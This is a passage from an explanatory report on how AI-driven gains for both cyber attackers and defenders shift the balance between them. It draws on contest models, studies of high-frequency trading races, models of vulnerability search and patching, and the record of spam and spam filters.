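States may spend less on arms when attack is much more effective than defence, because striking first then matters much more than having a slightly larger army. Suppose the odds of winning follow the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 1, and the two armies start out equal in size. If attack and defence are equally effective, an attacker that enlarges its army by 10% raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. If each attacking unit is worth nine defending ones, the same increase raises the chance only from 90% to 90.8%.

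The other reason is that wars are shorter. The paper treats a war as a series of operations, any of which may settle it. The war lasts five operations on average if each has a 20% chance of settling it, and 1.25 if each has an 80% chance.

The middle is worst because it combines the heaviest arms burden with the longest and most destructive wars:

| Balance | Arms burden | Chance of war | Size of a war |
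|---|---|---|---|
| Defence far ahead | Low | Low | No war expected |
| Neither far ahead | High | Intermediate | Large and long |
| Offence far ahead | Lower than in the middle | High | Smaller and shorter |

The last row is the worst by number of wars, but the middle row is the worst by military budgets. We can't infer much about welfare from an unchanged balance, because the balance could be unchanged in any of the three rows.

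In one of the paper's historical examples, Japan's warlords fought for more than a century without being able to conquer and hold much territory. Around 1600, new weapons and better organisation allowed three successive leaders to unite the country, and a long peace followed. The paper warns against reading this as a case for offensive weapons, partly because leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of attrition, as happened when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980.

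In this model, the benefit of offence comes largely from having no rival left, but a successful cyberattack still leaves rivals. A gang that breaks into a bank does not take over its defences, and other gangs can attack the same bank the next day. The rising cost of deterrence also applies to computer security, but the later recovery in the U-shaped curve probably doesn't.

### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

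Ewerhart starts from the difference formula, in which the odds depend on how many more units of effort one side makes than the other. The two sides may value the prize differently, and for any pair of values the model has exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms. In peace, neither side makes any effort. In submission, only the stronger side does. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps up a steady effort, while the weaker side usually does nothing, but occasionally strikes with more. In war, both sides vary their effort at random.

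A single pair of opponents can pass through all four as effort gets cheaper for both. Suppose the prize is worth $1,250 to one side and $100 to the other, and k is 0.04, as in the earlier examples:

| Cost of a unit, for both | Equilibrium | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Peace | 0 | 0 |
| $1 | Submission | 97 | 0 |
| 50 cents | Insurgency | 125 | 169 about 3% of the time, otherwise 0 |
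| 25 cents | War | Random | Random, sometimes 0 |

At 50 cents a unit, a strike costs the weaker side about $85 and wins the $100 prize 85% of the time. On average, the weaker side does as well by striking as by staying out, so it has no reason to strike more often. Attacks now occur where there were none at $1 a unit, but the weaker side's overall chance of winning rises only from 2% to about 3%.

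Opponents don't need to be very calculating to approach this equilibrium. Ewerhart proves that they do so if each side makes the best reply to the record of the other's past moves. This partly answers the worry that only Richardson's unthinking countries would arm in step.

In this model, making effort easier for both sides can end a peace but never restore one. Better technology for one side alone can turn war into submission, for which Ewerhart's example is the atomic bomb in 1945. It can also revive a conflict, as when the fur trade made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early seventeenth century. More luck in the outcome can turn war into peace.

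Ewerhart concludes that advances in weapons start conflicts more often than they end them, and reports that it was much harder to think of a conflict that ended peacefully because of a better weapon. Ewerhart bases the historical part of that claim on a handful of chosen cases, not on a count of wars. Technology can also reduce the value of what the sides are fighting over. Cheap desalination, for example, could calm a dispute over water.

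### A race measured in microseconds

Stock exchanges record both sides of a race in far more detail than armies do. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news arrives that makes the share worth £10.05. Other firms race to buy at the old price and make 5 pence, which traders call sniping, while the first firm races to cancel its offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide who gets the money.

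*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied two investments that follow the same American share index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moved, a gap briefly opened between them, and traders could profit by buying the cheaper investment and selling the more expensive one. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Faster trading raised the speed needed to profit from a gap but did not stop gaps from opening, so the typical profit per gap stayed about the same. The paper estimates that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

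In their model, speed doesn't help the firms as a group. If N equally fast firms race and one of them has posted the outdated offer, that firm has only a one-in-N chance of cancelling it in time. With six firms, the chance is one in six, and it stays the same if all six become ten times faster, although each has paid for new equipment. Such purchases have included microwave links, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges.

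Ordinary market data do not show who lost such a race, since a failed message leaves the list of offers unchanged. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to accept or cancel the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

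The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have been close enough together to look like a race. The winner was most often 5 to 10 microseconds ahead. A share's races took up about 0.04 seconds of the day in total but accounted for 22% of its trading volume.

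Snipers won about 90% of the races and cancellers about 10%. This does not mean that sniping technology was nine times better, because firms outside the six most successful racers had posted 58% of the offers that snipers took, and many of those firms had little chance of cancelling in time. The top six won 82% of races and also accounted for most of the losses.

An average race was worth only about £2. Other investors bear the cost because firms that post offers expect to lose some races and set their prices to cover the losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate race profits at 0.0042% of all trading, or 0.0053% of trading outside races. At the second rate, a pension fund that trades £1 million of shares pays about £53. Without the races, investors' cost of trading immediately would be about 17% lower.

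The study estimates that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how far apart in time two messages in a race may be. The figure is rough because it extrapolates from a few weeks of data from one exchange. It also measures the money at stake in the races, not what firms spent on speed. The races do harm, but electronic trading has on the whole made it cheaper to buy and sell shares.

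### Where traders and attackers differ

These trading races come closer to symmetric adoption than most conflicts do. The leading firms use similar equipment, and the same firm may try to snipe a stale quote in one race and cancel its own in the next. The races also show that when all firms become equally faster, the profit from winning can remain undiminished while outsiders keep paying for it. They resemble AI-aided attack and defence less closely in several other respects.

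Faster trading creates few new price gaps, because their number depends mainly on how much prices move. Cheaper attacks, however, make more victims worth attacking. The trading studies are therefore good evidence about the cost of a race, but they provide little evidence about whether equal adoption of AI by attackers and defenders would raise the number of attacks.

Trading races also differ from attacks in the losses they cause. In a trading race, the sniper's gain is roughly the other side's loss, and both are usually small. A thief who sells a hospital's records for a few thousand dollars may cause damage worth many times that. A small rise in successful attacks could therefore matter more than a large rise in races over £2.

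Software defenders have one advantage over traders, because a repair can go on protecting everyone who installs it, while cancelling an offer protects a trader only until the next price movement starts another race. But a repair takes several steps and a cancellation takes a single message, so a software defender with tools as good as the attacker's can still finish much later.

An exchange also sets the rules of the race between its traders, and could remove the reward for being slightly faster by processing orders in batches. It can identify every participant and count every failed attempt. Nobody can do this for attacks on computers, because intruders hide their failures and many defenders never notice the attempts their systems stopped.

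## Models of cyberattack and defence with AI

The contest and arms-race models could apply to almost any rivals. Models of attacks on software describe a situation particular to computers, in which both sides search the same program for the same mistakes and may eventually find them all. Equal growth in effort can then shift the balance between them, which is the main challenge to the premise that equal gains leave it unchanged.

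### Searching the same program

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the program's maintainers do not. A program has N flaws. Over some period, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. If both find the same flaw, the defender fixes it and the attacker gains nothing from it. Any given flaw has a chance of (N − D)/N of escaping the defender, so the attacker ends up on average with

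A(N − D)/N

usable flaws, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. For a program with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard, this gives:

| Flaws found by each side | Chance that a flaw the attacker finds is usable | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
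| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once each side has found half the flaws, further searching leaves the attacker with fewer to use, because the defender finds more of the same ones. If both sides double their effort and find four flaws each instead of two, the average number the attacker can use rises from 1.6 to 2.4. If they double it again and find eight each, the average falls back to 1.6.

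The effect of AI therefore depends on how thoroughly both sides searched for flaws before. Suppose AI lets each side search ten times as much on the same budget. If each used to find one flaw in ten, each now finds them all, and the attacker has no usable flaws left. If each used to find one in a hundred, each now finds ten in a hundred, and the attacker's usable flaws rise from about one in a hundred to nine in a hundred.

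As both sides find more flaws, the balance per discovery keeps moving towards the defender, even while the number of usable flaws is rising. But an attacker who needs only one flaw is hardly worse off until the defender has found them all. When each side has found nine out of ten, the attacker still has a 90% chance of holding the one that the defender missed. Layers of defence help by forcing the attacker to use more than one flaw. According to Mozilla, an attacker on Firefox usually has to combine a bug in the part that displays web pages with another in the barrier around it. An attacker who needs two usable flaws has a 62% chance of holding them when each side has found eight of the ten, and no chance when each has found nine.

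For simplicity, the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that each side finds flaws at a steady rate until none are left. The last assumption favours defenders, since the remaining flaws are probably harder to find. If each unit of effort instead turns up a random flaw, which the searcher may already have, ten units on each side leave the attacker with 2.3 usable flaws on average rather than zero. With 20 units each, the average falls to 1.1, and with 50 it falls to 0.05. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that the rise and fall still occurs with diminishing returns, though defenders have to search much longer to benefit.

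AI could help defenders by leading both sides to find the same flaws. If both use the same model, the defender may already have fixed whatever the attacker finds. People searching by hand seem to overlap less. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders found, so looking for them did little good. The formula gives the same result when flaws are plentiful. If each side finds ten out of 1,000, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has also found a given flaw that the attacker finds.

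Armies show the same rise and fall when they fight along a front of limited length. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, the front has ten points, each side can fit one unit of troops at a point, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender spreads its troops evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its troops. On average, 1.2 units get through when each side has two units, but none get through when each side has five.

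Missile defence does not show this pattern. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the defender fires one interceptor at each. If interceptors work 80% of the time and half of the remaining missiles hit, the ship takes one hit on average. With 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, it takes ten, even though each missile is as likely to hit as before. The defender cannot solve this by firing far more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

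Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for later work. Filtering mail looks more like missile defence than like searching for software flaws, since there is no fixed stock of scam messages to use up. Their result therefore challenges the premise of an unchanged balance between attack and defence much more for software flaws than for phishing.

### When new flaws keep appearing

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that no new flaws appear. In its example, 0.8 new flaws appear per period. The defender takes four periods on average to discover a flaw and another five to get it through the patching queue.

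Meanwhile, some attackers arrive at the flaw on their own, and each attacker already there draws in others at a rate of 0.4 per period. Attackers exploit the flaw and leave at a rate of 0.25, so their number grows at a net rate of 0.15. On average, attackers exploit a flaw 34 times before the patch.

AI then doubles the speed at which attackers arrive and draw in others, and the speed at which the defender discovers and patches flaws. The number of attackers now grows at a rate of 0.55 per period, while the defender discovers flaws at a rate of only 0.5. Most flaws still attract few attackers, but the rare ones that stay undiscovered for a long time attract so many that the average number of exploits becomes infinite. Real attackers would run out of victims, and in another version of the model, where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite.

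The outcome is very sensitive to which rates AI doubles. Applying the paper's formula to two further cases gives:

| What doubles | Exploits per flaw, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 |
| Attackers' arrival and recruitment; discovery and patching | No limit |
| All of these, and the speed at which attackers exploit and leave | 6.6 |
| All of these, and the rate at which new flaws appear | 34, for twice as many flaws per period |

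In the third case, exploits fall because attackers leave before drawing in many others. It is doubtful that automated attackers would leave so early, since they could exploit one victim and move straight on to the next. In the last case, everything happens twice as fast, so the number of exploits per flaw stays the same but the number per period doubles. Yun and colleagues got their constant balance by speeding everything up in this way.

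Cosandal and colleagues' more reliable conclusion is that the slowest step limits a defender. In their example, patching was slower at first, but discovery became the slower step after AI doubled both rates. Speeding up patching further would not have made the average finite again.

### Attacks that wear down the defence

In these models, AI gives each side more or faster effort. In Bono's model, it gives the attacker a second advantage. It makes attacks stronger, and it also makes the defender's own AI less effective, for instance by learning what a detector misses. The chance of a breach is

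q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here a and d are the amounts of AI that the attacker and defender use, and q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither uses any. As the attacker uses more AI, h(a) rises from 1 and δ(a), the effectiveness of a unit of defensive AI, falls. The last term, s, measures how much useful information the defender gets from its systems.

Suppose q₀ is 10%, the defender has nine units of AI, and δ and s both start at 1. The chance of a breach is then 1.1%. If the attacker's AI doubles the strength of an attack, the chance rises to 2.2%. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defence, the chance rises to 3.9%. To get back to 1.1%, the defender would need 38 units, more than four times as many as before.

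Bono then asks whose next unit of AI matters more. The arms race ratio, R, is the increase in q from a little more attacker AI divided by the decrease in q from a little more defender AI:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds) / [h(a)δ(a)s] + |δ′(a)|d / δ(a)

The primes in h′ and δ′ denote rates of change. The first term of R comes from stronger attacks and the second from worn-down defences. When R is above 1, the attacker's next unit of AI has a larger effect than the defender's. The second term is zero when the defender has no AI to wear down, and it grows as the defender invests. For example, suppose the attacker has no AI yet, and its first units would strengthen attacks and wear down defences at a rate of 50% per unit. With δ and s at 1, R is 0.5 + d. The defender's next unit has the larger effect until the defender has half a unit, and after that the attacker's does.

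The outcome over time depends on how quickly attacker AI wears down defences. If it does so slowly, the attacker stops using AI once the defence is moderately strong. If it does so at a moderate rate, both sides invest, though they may overshoot before settling. If it does so quickly, both invest heavily and settle into an expensive stalemate. Bono illustrates these three regimes with numerical examples. Even in the first regime, the attacker gives up only AI and can still attack by conventional means, with some chance of success under the formula.

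The model does not imply Bono's claim that R is high in the expensive stalemate. Where both sides invest, each stops when its next unit is worth exactly what it costs. R then equals the attacker's unit cost divided by its gain from a breach, divided by the corresponding ratio for the defender. It doesn't depend on how fast defences wear down, and an equal fall in both costs leaves it unchanged.

The attacker's chance of success can still change a great deal. Suppose a breach would gain the attacker $100 and cost the defender $100, q₀ is 20%, and s is 1. Let h(a) be the square root of 1 + a and δ(a) be 1/(1 + a), which fits the paper's assumptions:

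| Cost of a unit of AI, for both | Attacker's units | Defender's units | Total spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 17.5 | 6.2 | $23.70 | 45% |
| 10 cents | 156 | 52 | $20.80 | 70% |

Here equal gains favour the attacker, and spending falls slightly. If attacker AI has a limited effect, so that h and δ level off, cheaper AI eventually helps the defender instead, and each tenfold fall in both costs divides the attacker's chance of success by about three. The model allows either outcome, and Bono does not estimate from data which is more realistic.

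Bono's result about large organisations follows from simple algebra. Suppose a company has 20 systems to protect and its analysts must divide their attention among them. If warnings from one system don't help protect the others, the ratio R starts out 20 times higher than for a single system. If every warning helps equally on all 20, R is the same as for one, but the total risk still rises with each added system because it gives the attacker another way in.

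The proof that there is only one equilibrium in which both sides invest is less reliable. It assumes that the attacker anticipates the defender's response, as though the attacker moved first, but in the equilibrium each side takes the other's choice as given. The conclusion may still be true. Bono's proof that the race settles down from any starting point assumes that there is only one equilibrium.

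Bono argues that companies spend too much on private defence, because some of the protection each one buys comes from diverting attackers to others. Bono also argues that companies share too little information about attacks, because a company that contributes a warning bears the burden while everyone benefits. These are two of the paper's most interesting conclusions, and both are plausible, but the paper doesn't prove them or solve a model with several defenders. The first also depends on attackers moving on to another target. If a stronger defence makes them give up altogether, it helps other companies too.

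### The cost at which attackers give up

Majumdar and Chavan treat each flaw as a race. The attacker searches with effort a, and each unit of effort finds the flaw at rate r. The defender finds it at rate m. The attacker therefore gets there first with probability ra/(ra + m). It then gains v per unit of time until the defender repairs the damage, which takes 1/μ on average. If a unit of effort costs c, the attacker's expected profit is

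(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first bit of effort is the most productive. If even that isn't worth its cost, the attacker doesn't search at all, which happens when

mμ ≥ vr/c

Suppose r, m and μ are all 1 and v is 4. The attacker gives up if effort costs 4 or more. If effort costs 1, the attacker searches and has a 50% chance of getting in. If effort costs 0.1, the chance rises to 84%.

A defender can respond by buying faster discovery or faster repair, but may not think it worthwhile. In one experiment, each unit of discovery speed costs 0.6, each unit of repair speed costs 1.2, and the defender loses 8 per unit of time that an intruder is inside. When the attacker's cost is 0.6, the defender buys just enough to deter it. When the attacker's cost falls to 0.25, deterrence would cost the defender 5.0, so it does better to buy less protection and accept a 58% chance of a break-in, for a total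 cost of about 3.7. When the attacker's cost is 0.125, the defender stops buying faster discovery and spends only on faster repair, which gets intruders out sooner.

The experiment lowers only the attacker's cost. Under symmetric adoption the defender's costs fall too, and the paper's formulas show what happens when the attacker's cost falls tenfold from 0.6 to 0.06:

| What becomes ten times cheaper for the defender | Cost of deterrence | Does the defender buy it? |
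|---|---|---|
| Discovery and repair | 1.2 (down from 2.6) | Yes |
| Discovery only | 3.1 | Yes |
| Neither | 12.1 | No, and 81% of attacks succeed |

Equal gains from AI make deterrence cheaper in this model because the defender finds more flaws before the attacker does and removes intruders sooner when the attacker finds a flaw first. If AI also made the defender's existing staff ten times faster at both tasks, attacks would stop without any new spending.

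That result assumes that intruders gain as much per hour from a break-in as they did before AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a security company's demonstration in which AI agents stole data in a tiny fraction of the usual time. If intruders also gained ten times as much per hour, the threshold would rise a hundredfold, and their chance of getting in would be the same as before AI.

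The model also assumes that the attacker can see how strong the defence is before deciding, which real attackers often can't. It covers one opportunity at a time, so it does not show what happens when AI multiplies the number of opportunities.

### Other limits on the number of attacks

Reducing the effort an attack takes may produce few extra attacks if something else is holding attackers back. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes several such restraints, drawing partly on a panel of experts. One is diminishing returns. A scammer who writes to particular employees of a company will start with those who are easy to identify and have revealed useful details online. AI lets the scammer write to more people, but the additional targets are less promising.

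The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits how much attacks increase. Suppose an attack takes ten hours: eight to find victims and write to them, and two to launder the money. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the attack takes 2.8 hours, so the attacker can carry out 3.6 times as many attacks in a week. If AI later makes laundering ten times faster too, the number jumps to ten times the original. The Golden Gate Institute therefore expects the largest effects when AI can do all the slow steps in an attack. Automating a step that was already quick changes little. One panellist said that governments' hackers are usually short of intelligence about their targets, not technical skill.

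An attack method can also stop working because it is used. Suppose one in 1,000 scam messages leads somebody to report it, and the report lets the mail company block all similar messages. The method then lasts for about 1,000 messages. Sending them faster only uses up the method sooner, so the yearly total depends on how quickly the scammer can invent new methods. A panellist described this pattern in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. When attackers find a cheap new way to break in, attacks spike, and within a couple of weeks the attackers run out of vulnerable victims.

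This restraint weakens if blocking takes time. If the mail company needs an hour to respond to a report, a scammer who can send ten times as many messages in that hour gets ten times as many through. The restraint also works only among people who share warnings. When one company blocks a method, a scammer can try it on another.

Fear of retaliation also restrains attackers. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. States hold back partly because their own systems are vulnerable. But AI could bring in attackers with less to lose, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI will also make attacks harder to trace. Investigators often identify attackers from reused code, working hours and habits, and an AI system could vary all of these.

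When attacks increase, companies train their staff and software makers give security a higher priority. This may bring the number of successful attacks back down, but only because everyone spends more on defence. These responses also come after attacks have increased, so a rapid rise could do a lot of damage first.

All these restraints work better against an increase in the number of attacks than against an improvement in their quality. If AI makes each attack more convincing or harder to detect, an attacker can do more harm without drawing the attention that more attacks would bring. It is hard to tell from current evidence how well the restraints are working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but its effect on their frequency is unknown. Recorded attacks may have become more frequent partly because defenders have got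 better at detecting them.

### Organisations that adopt late

Every model here that favours the defender assumes that the defender acts. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone object that many organisations don't. They criticise Garfinkel and Dafoe's approach for presuming that defenders recognise the risk and can respond in time. They focus on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity besides a password.

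Neglecting security may have made financial sense when there were too few attackers to target most companies. Even organisations that know about their weaknesses can be slow to fix them. In March 2017, the credit-reporting agency Equifax received a warning about a serious flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Intruders got in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems, which might well have prevented the theft.

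Late adopters can be worse off because other defenders have improved. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI makes it easier to work backwards from the patch to an attack. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who had GPT-4 compare versions of a program and write a working attack on the older one. Suppose the maintainers in the ten-flaw example find and patch every flaw. A company that installs all the patches has no flaws left, but a company that installs none still has all ten, and attackers can now use the patches to find each one.

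In the queueing model by Yun and colleagues, attackers exploit 13.23 flaws per period if only they use AI, compared with 8.24 if both sides do.

Attackers can also choose whom to attack. Suppose nine companies use AI to cut their chance of being breached to 1% per attempt, while a tenth stays at 20%. The average is 2.9%, but an attacker who can identify the tenth company and target it will succeed 20% of the time. Individual contests can therefore be very unequal even when attackers and defenders across the economy adopt AI equally.

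Careful organisations might protect careless ones if attacks could spread only between neighbours. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) simulate a population whose members copy whatever strategy is succeeding. When each member interacts only with its four nearest neighbours, defenders form clusters that suppress attacks. When all members can interact with each other, attackers and defenders coexist under a wide range of conditions. The internet seems closer to the second case, since ordinary tools can scan every address in its older IPv4 system within minutes.

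When organizations neglect security, the damage often falls on other people. The WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted British hospitals, while the attackers collected only about $250,000. Companies that ignore the costs to others when they set their security budgets will spend too little, even if good tools are cheap.

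The best reply to Murphy and Stone is that software maintainers can check a program before anyone else can attack it. If attackers and maintainers start searching a released program at the same time with equally good tools, the attackers will find about half of the flaws first. If the maintainers search before release, they can fix what they find before attackers see the program. Customers with no security staff benefit too, because those flaws are fixed before they receive the product.

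Murphy and Stone accept this and expect it to help defenders considerably in the long run. In 2025 they objected that most of the code in use already existed, and that AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Mozilla's 2026 fixes have weakened that objection, since they were made to a browser with decades of old code. But customers benefit from a new version only if they install it, and some makers of older products have gone out of business. Checking the program also doesn't protect against a forgotten server, a badly chosen setting or an employee who gives away a password.

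## Spam and spam filters from the 1990s to AI-written mail

Spammers and mail companies have been automating their work against each other since the 1990s. This is the longest record of an internet conflict in which both sides got cheaper tools. Nobody has measured whether their costs fell by the same factor, so the record is only a rough guide to what happens when AI helps both sides equally. Most spam is bulk advertising, while phishing mail is rarer but does more harm per message.

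### From blocklists to statistical filters

Spam spread in the mid-1990s, when businesses began using the internet and found they could email thousands of people for almost nothing. Two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a list of computers that had sent spam so that mail servers could refuse messages from them. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), such blocklists pushed spammers to send through machines with no record of sending spam. This led to large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers run by one controller.

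Other filters checked the words in a message. A typical keyword filter gave points for suspicious phrases and blocked the message if the total was too high. Spammers misspelled the words to avoid detection, and someone then had to write new rules by hand.

Statistical filters, which became popular around 2002, work out the rules from mail that people have already sorted. They use Bayes' rule, which updates the odds that a message is spam with each word it contains:

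odds after = odds before × (how often the word appears in spam ÷ how often it appears in wanted mail)

Suppose half of a user's mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and the filter has counted these words:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of wanted mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| free | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| Tuesday | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

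A message with "free" and "pharmacy" has odds of 20 × 5, or 100 to 1, of being spam, which is a probability of 99%. A filter that blocks everything above 90% would block it. The calculation treats the words as independent, which they aren't, but such filters worked well anyway.

A spammer can exploit the same arithmetic by adding "Tuesday" and "meeting". The odds that the message is spam fall to 2 to 1, or 67%, and it gets through. This was harder in practice, because the spammer had to guess which words a particular person's filter associated with legitimate mail. At a conference in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two such attacks on one filter. One failed, and the other worked but was impractical. Spammers also put their text into images, with some harmless words alongside for the filter to read, and filter makers responded with software that reads text in images.

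The proportion of mail that is spam also affects the calculation. If nine in ten messages are spam, the odds start at 9 to 1, and the padded message is back at 18 to 1, or a 95% chance of being spam. But so is a real message from a pharmacist about a free meeting on Tuesday. More spam therefore makes ambiguous mail more suspicious, even if neither spammers nor their victims have changed how they write.

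Large mail providers later trained filters on the mail of millions of people. When many users report similar messages, the provider can block the rest of the campaign. Spammers responded with software that made every copy slightly different. Kanich and colleagues concluded in 2008 that this adaptation had changed how spammers work without changing the spam problem much.

### How much mail is spam, and how much arrives

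Spam took up most of the world's email for years. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* puts its share at 44.99%, and the security company's earlier annual reports show a long decline:

| Year | Spam as a share of all email | Spam messages per other message |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85% | 5.7 |
| 2014 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 57% | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 49% | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 45% | 0.8 |

Other estimates still put the share at around 90% in 2014, so the date of the decline is uncertain. Such figures differ partly because only some counts include mail that servers reject immediately.

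Spam's share of mail can fall without spammers sending less. If other mail has grown sevenfold since 2009, the number of spam messages is about the same as it was then. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008.

Spam could make up the great majority of all mail sent while very little of it reached people who used a large provider. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to a spam campaign's mailing lists. About one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through one in 760. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, so they don't show which filter was best.

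Sales per message seem to have fallen steeply as well. A 2003 newspaper investigation reported that one American spammer made about 360 sales of a herbal stimulant per million messages. The campaign that Kanich and colleagues studied made one sale per 12 million, a rate about 4,500 times lower. The products were different and the first figure is an anecdote, so filters don't account for all of the difference.

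Filters have done less to stop phishing. The industry group APWG counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million in 2024 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report*). Kaspersky's software blocked 554 million attempts to follow phishing links in 2025. Some of those links didn't come by email, but clearly many lures still reach people.

### 350 million messages and 28 sales

To learn how much spam earns, Kanich and colleagues took over part of the Storm botnet, a working spam operation. A few master servers issued orders, some hijacked computers relayed them, and a large number of other hijacked computers sent the mail. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own machines, which Storm then used as relays.

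These machines changed the orders that passed through them. The workers sent the same advertisements to the same people, but the links now led to the researchers' copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no money or personal details. The researchers counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page, so the true number of buyers may have been somewhat lower. They also had to exclude the 87% of page requests that were automated, many from security companies.

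*Spamalytics* ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008 and covered about 1.5% of Storm's output. The pharmacy campaign produced these results:

| Stage | Number | Out of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | |
| Accepted by a mail server | 82.7 million (estimated) | about 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | about 1 in 7,900 |
| Sales | 28 | about 1 in 380 |

All but one of the 28 buyers wanted male-enhancement products. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88, a little over $100 a day, or about $7,000 a day when scaled up to the whole botnet. Kanich and colleagues calculated that the campaign would bring in roughly $3.5 million in a year, though they warned against relying on such a small sample.

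Hiring a spammer reportedly cost slightly under $80 per million messages, so the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send at that price. It earned less than $8 per million messages, and the sender probably had to give half of that to the pharmacy, so someone who paid the market price would have lost about 95% of their money. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the people who ran Storm were running the campaign for themselves, since the owners of the hijacked computers paid for the electricity and internet connections and the main cost left would have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

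Storm also used spam to grow. Two other campaigns in the study sent fake greeting cards that invited people to download a program. Of about 124 million messages, 541 led someone to run the harmless program the researchers had substituted. If the real program had worked as often, Storm as a whole could have gained 3,500 to 8,500 new computers a day from such campaigns.

### Why a better filter can bring more spam

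Kanich and colleagues report that content filters forced spammers to send more messages. A filter makes each message less valuable, but when it blocks the first message to somebody, that person remains a possible customer, so a second message to the same address becomes worth sending.

Suppose that reaching a person with an offer is worth one cent to the spammer on average, that a message costs a hundredth of a cent to send ($100 per million), and that people need to see the offer only once. The spammer rewords the message for each try, and the filter judges each version independently. If the filter lets through a share p of messages, the kth message to the same person is worth

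p(1 − p)^(k−1) cents

because it helps only if it gets through and all the earlier ones failed. The spammer keeps sending until that value falls to the cost of a message.

| Share let through | Messages per person at $100 per million | People reached | Messages per person at $10 per million | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 6 | 98% | 9 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 22 | 90% | 44 | 99% |
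| 2% | 35 | 51% | 149 | 95% |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 230 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If sending a million messages costs $100, a mail company that tightens its filter from letting through 50% of spam to letting through 2% receives nearly six times as much spam, though only about half as many people see it. At 1%, the spammer quits because even the first message is not worth sending. The volume of spam therefore peaks shortly before the filter becomes tight enough to make spamming unprofitable.

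When sending gets ten times cheaper, a filter that lets through 1% of spam no longer deters the spammer, who now sends 230 messages per person, and nine in ten people see the offer. As in the phishing example, the share of spam a filter can let through and still deter the spammer has fallen tenfold. If a mail company's filter keeps letting through 2% of spam while sending gets cheaper, more spam will reach both its servers and its users' inboxes.

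As with other repeated attacks, sending more messages helps a spammer only if they don't all fail together. Filters that recognise whole campaigns can therefore reduce the volume of spam when stricter filtering of single messages may not. Software that makes the messages differ more has the opposite effect.

Storm's profits suggest that many spammers were close to quitting. Anyone who hired a spammer at $80 per million emails to sell pills would have lost money, so only people with their own botnet could afford to continue. Kanich and colleagues thought such thin margins would make spammers vulnerable to new defences. Spam's share of email fell in the following years, but it is hard to say how much filters contributed, because spammers also lost hosting companies such as McColo and, later, some of the banks that processed their payments.

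### What spam costs everyone else

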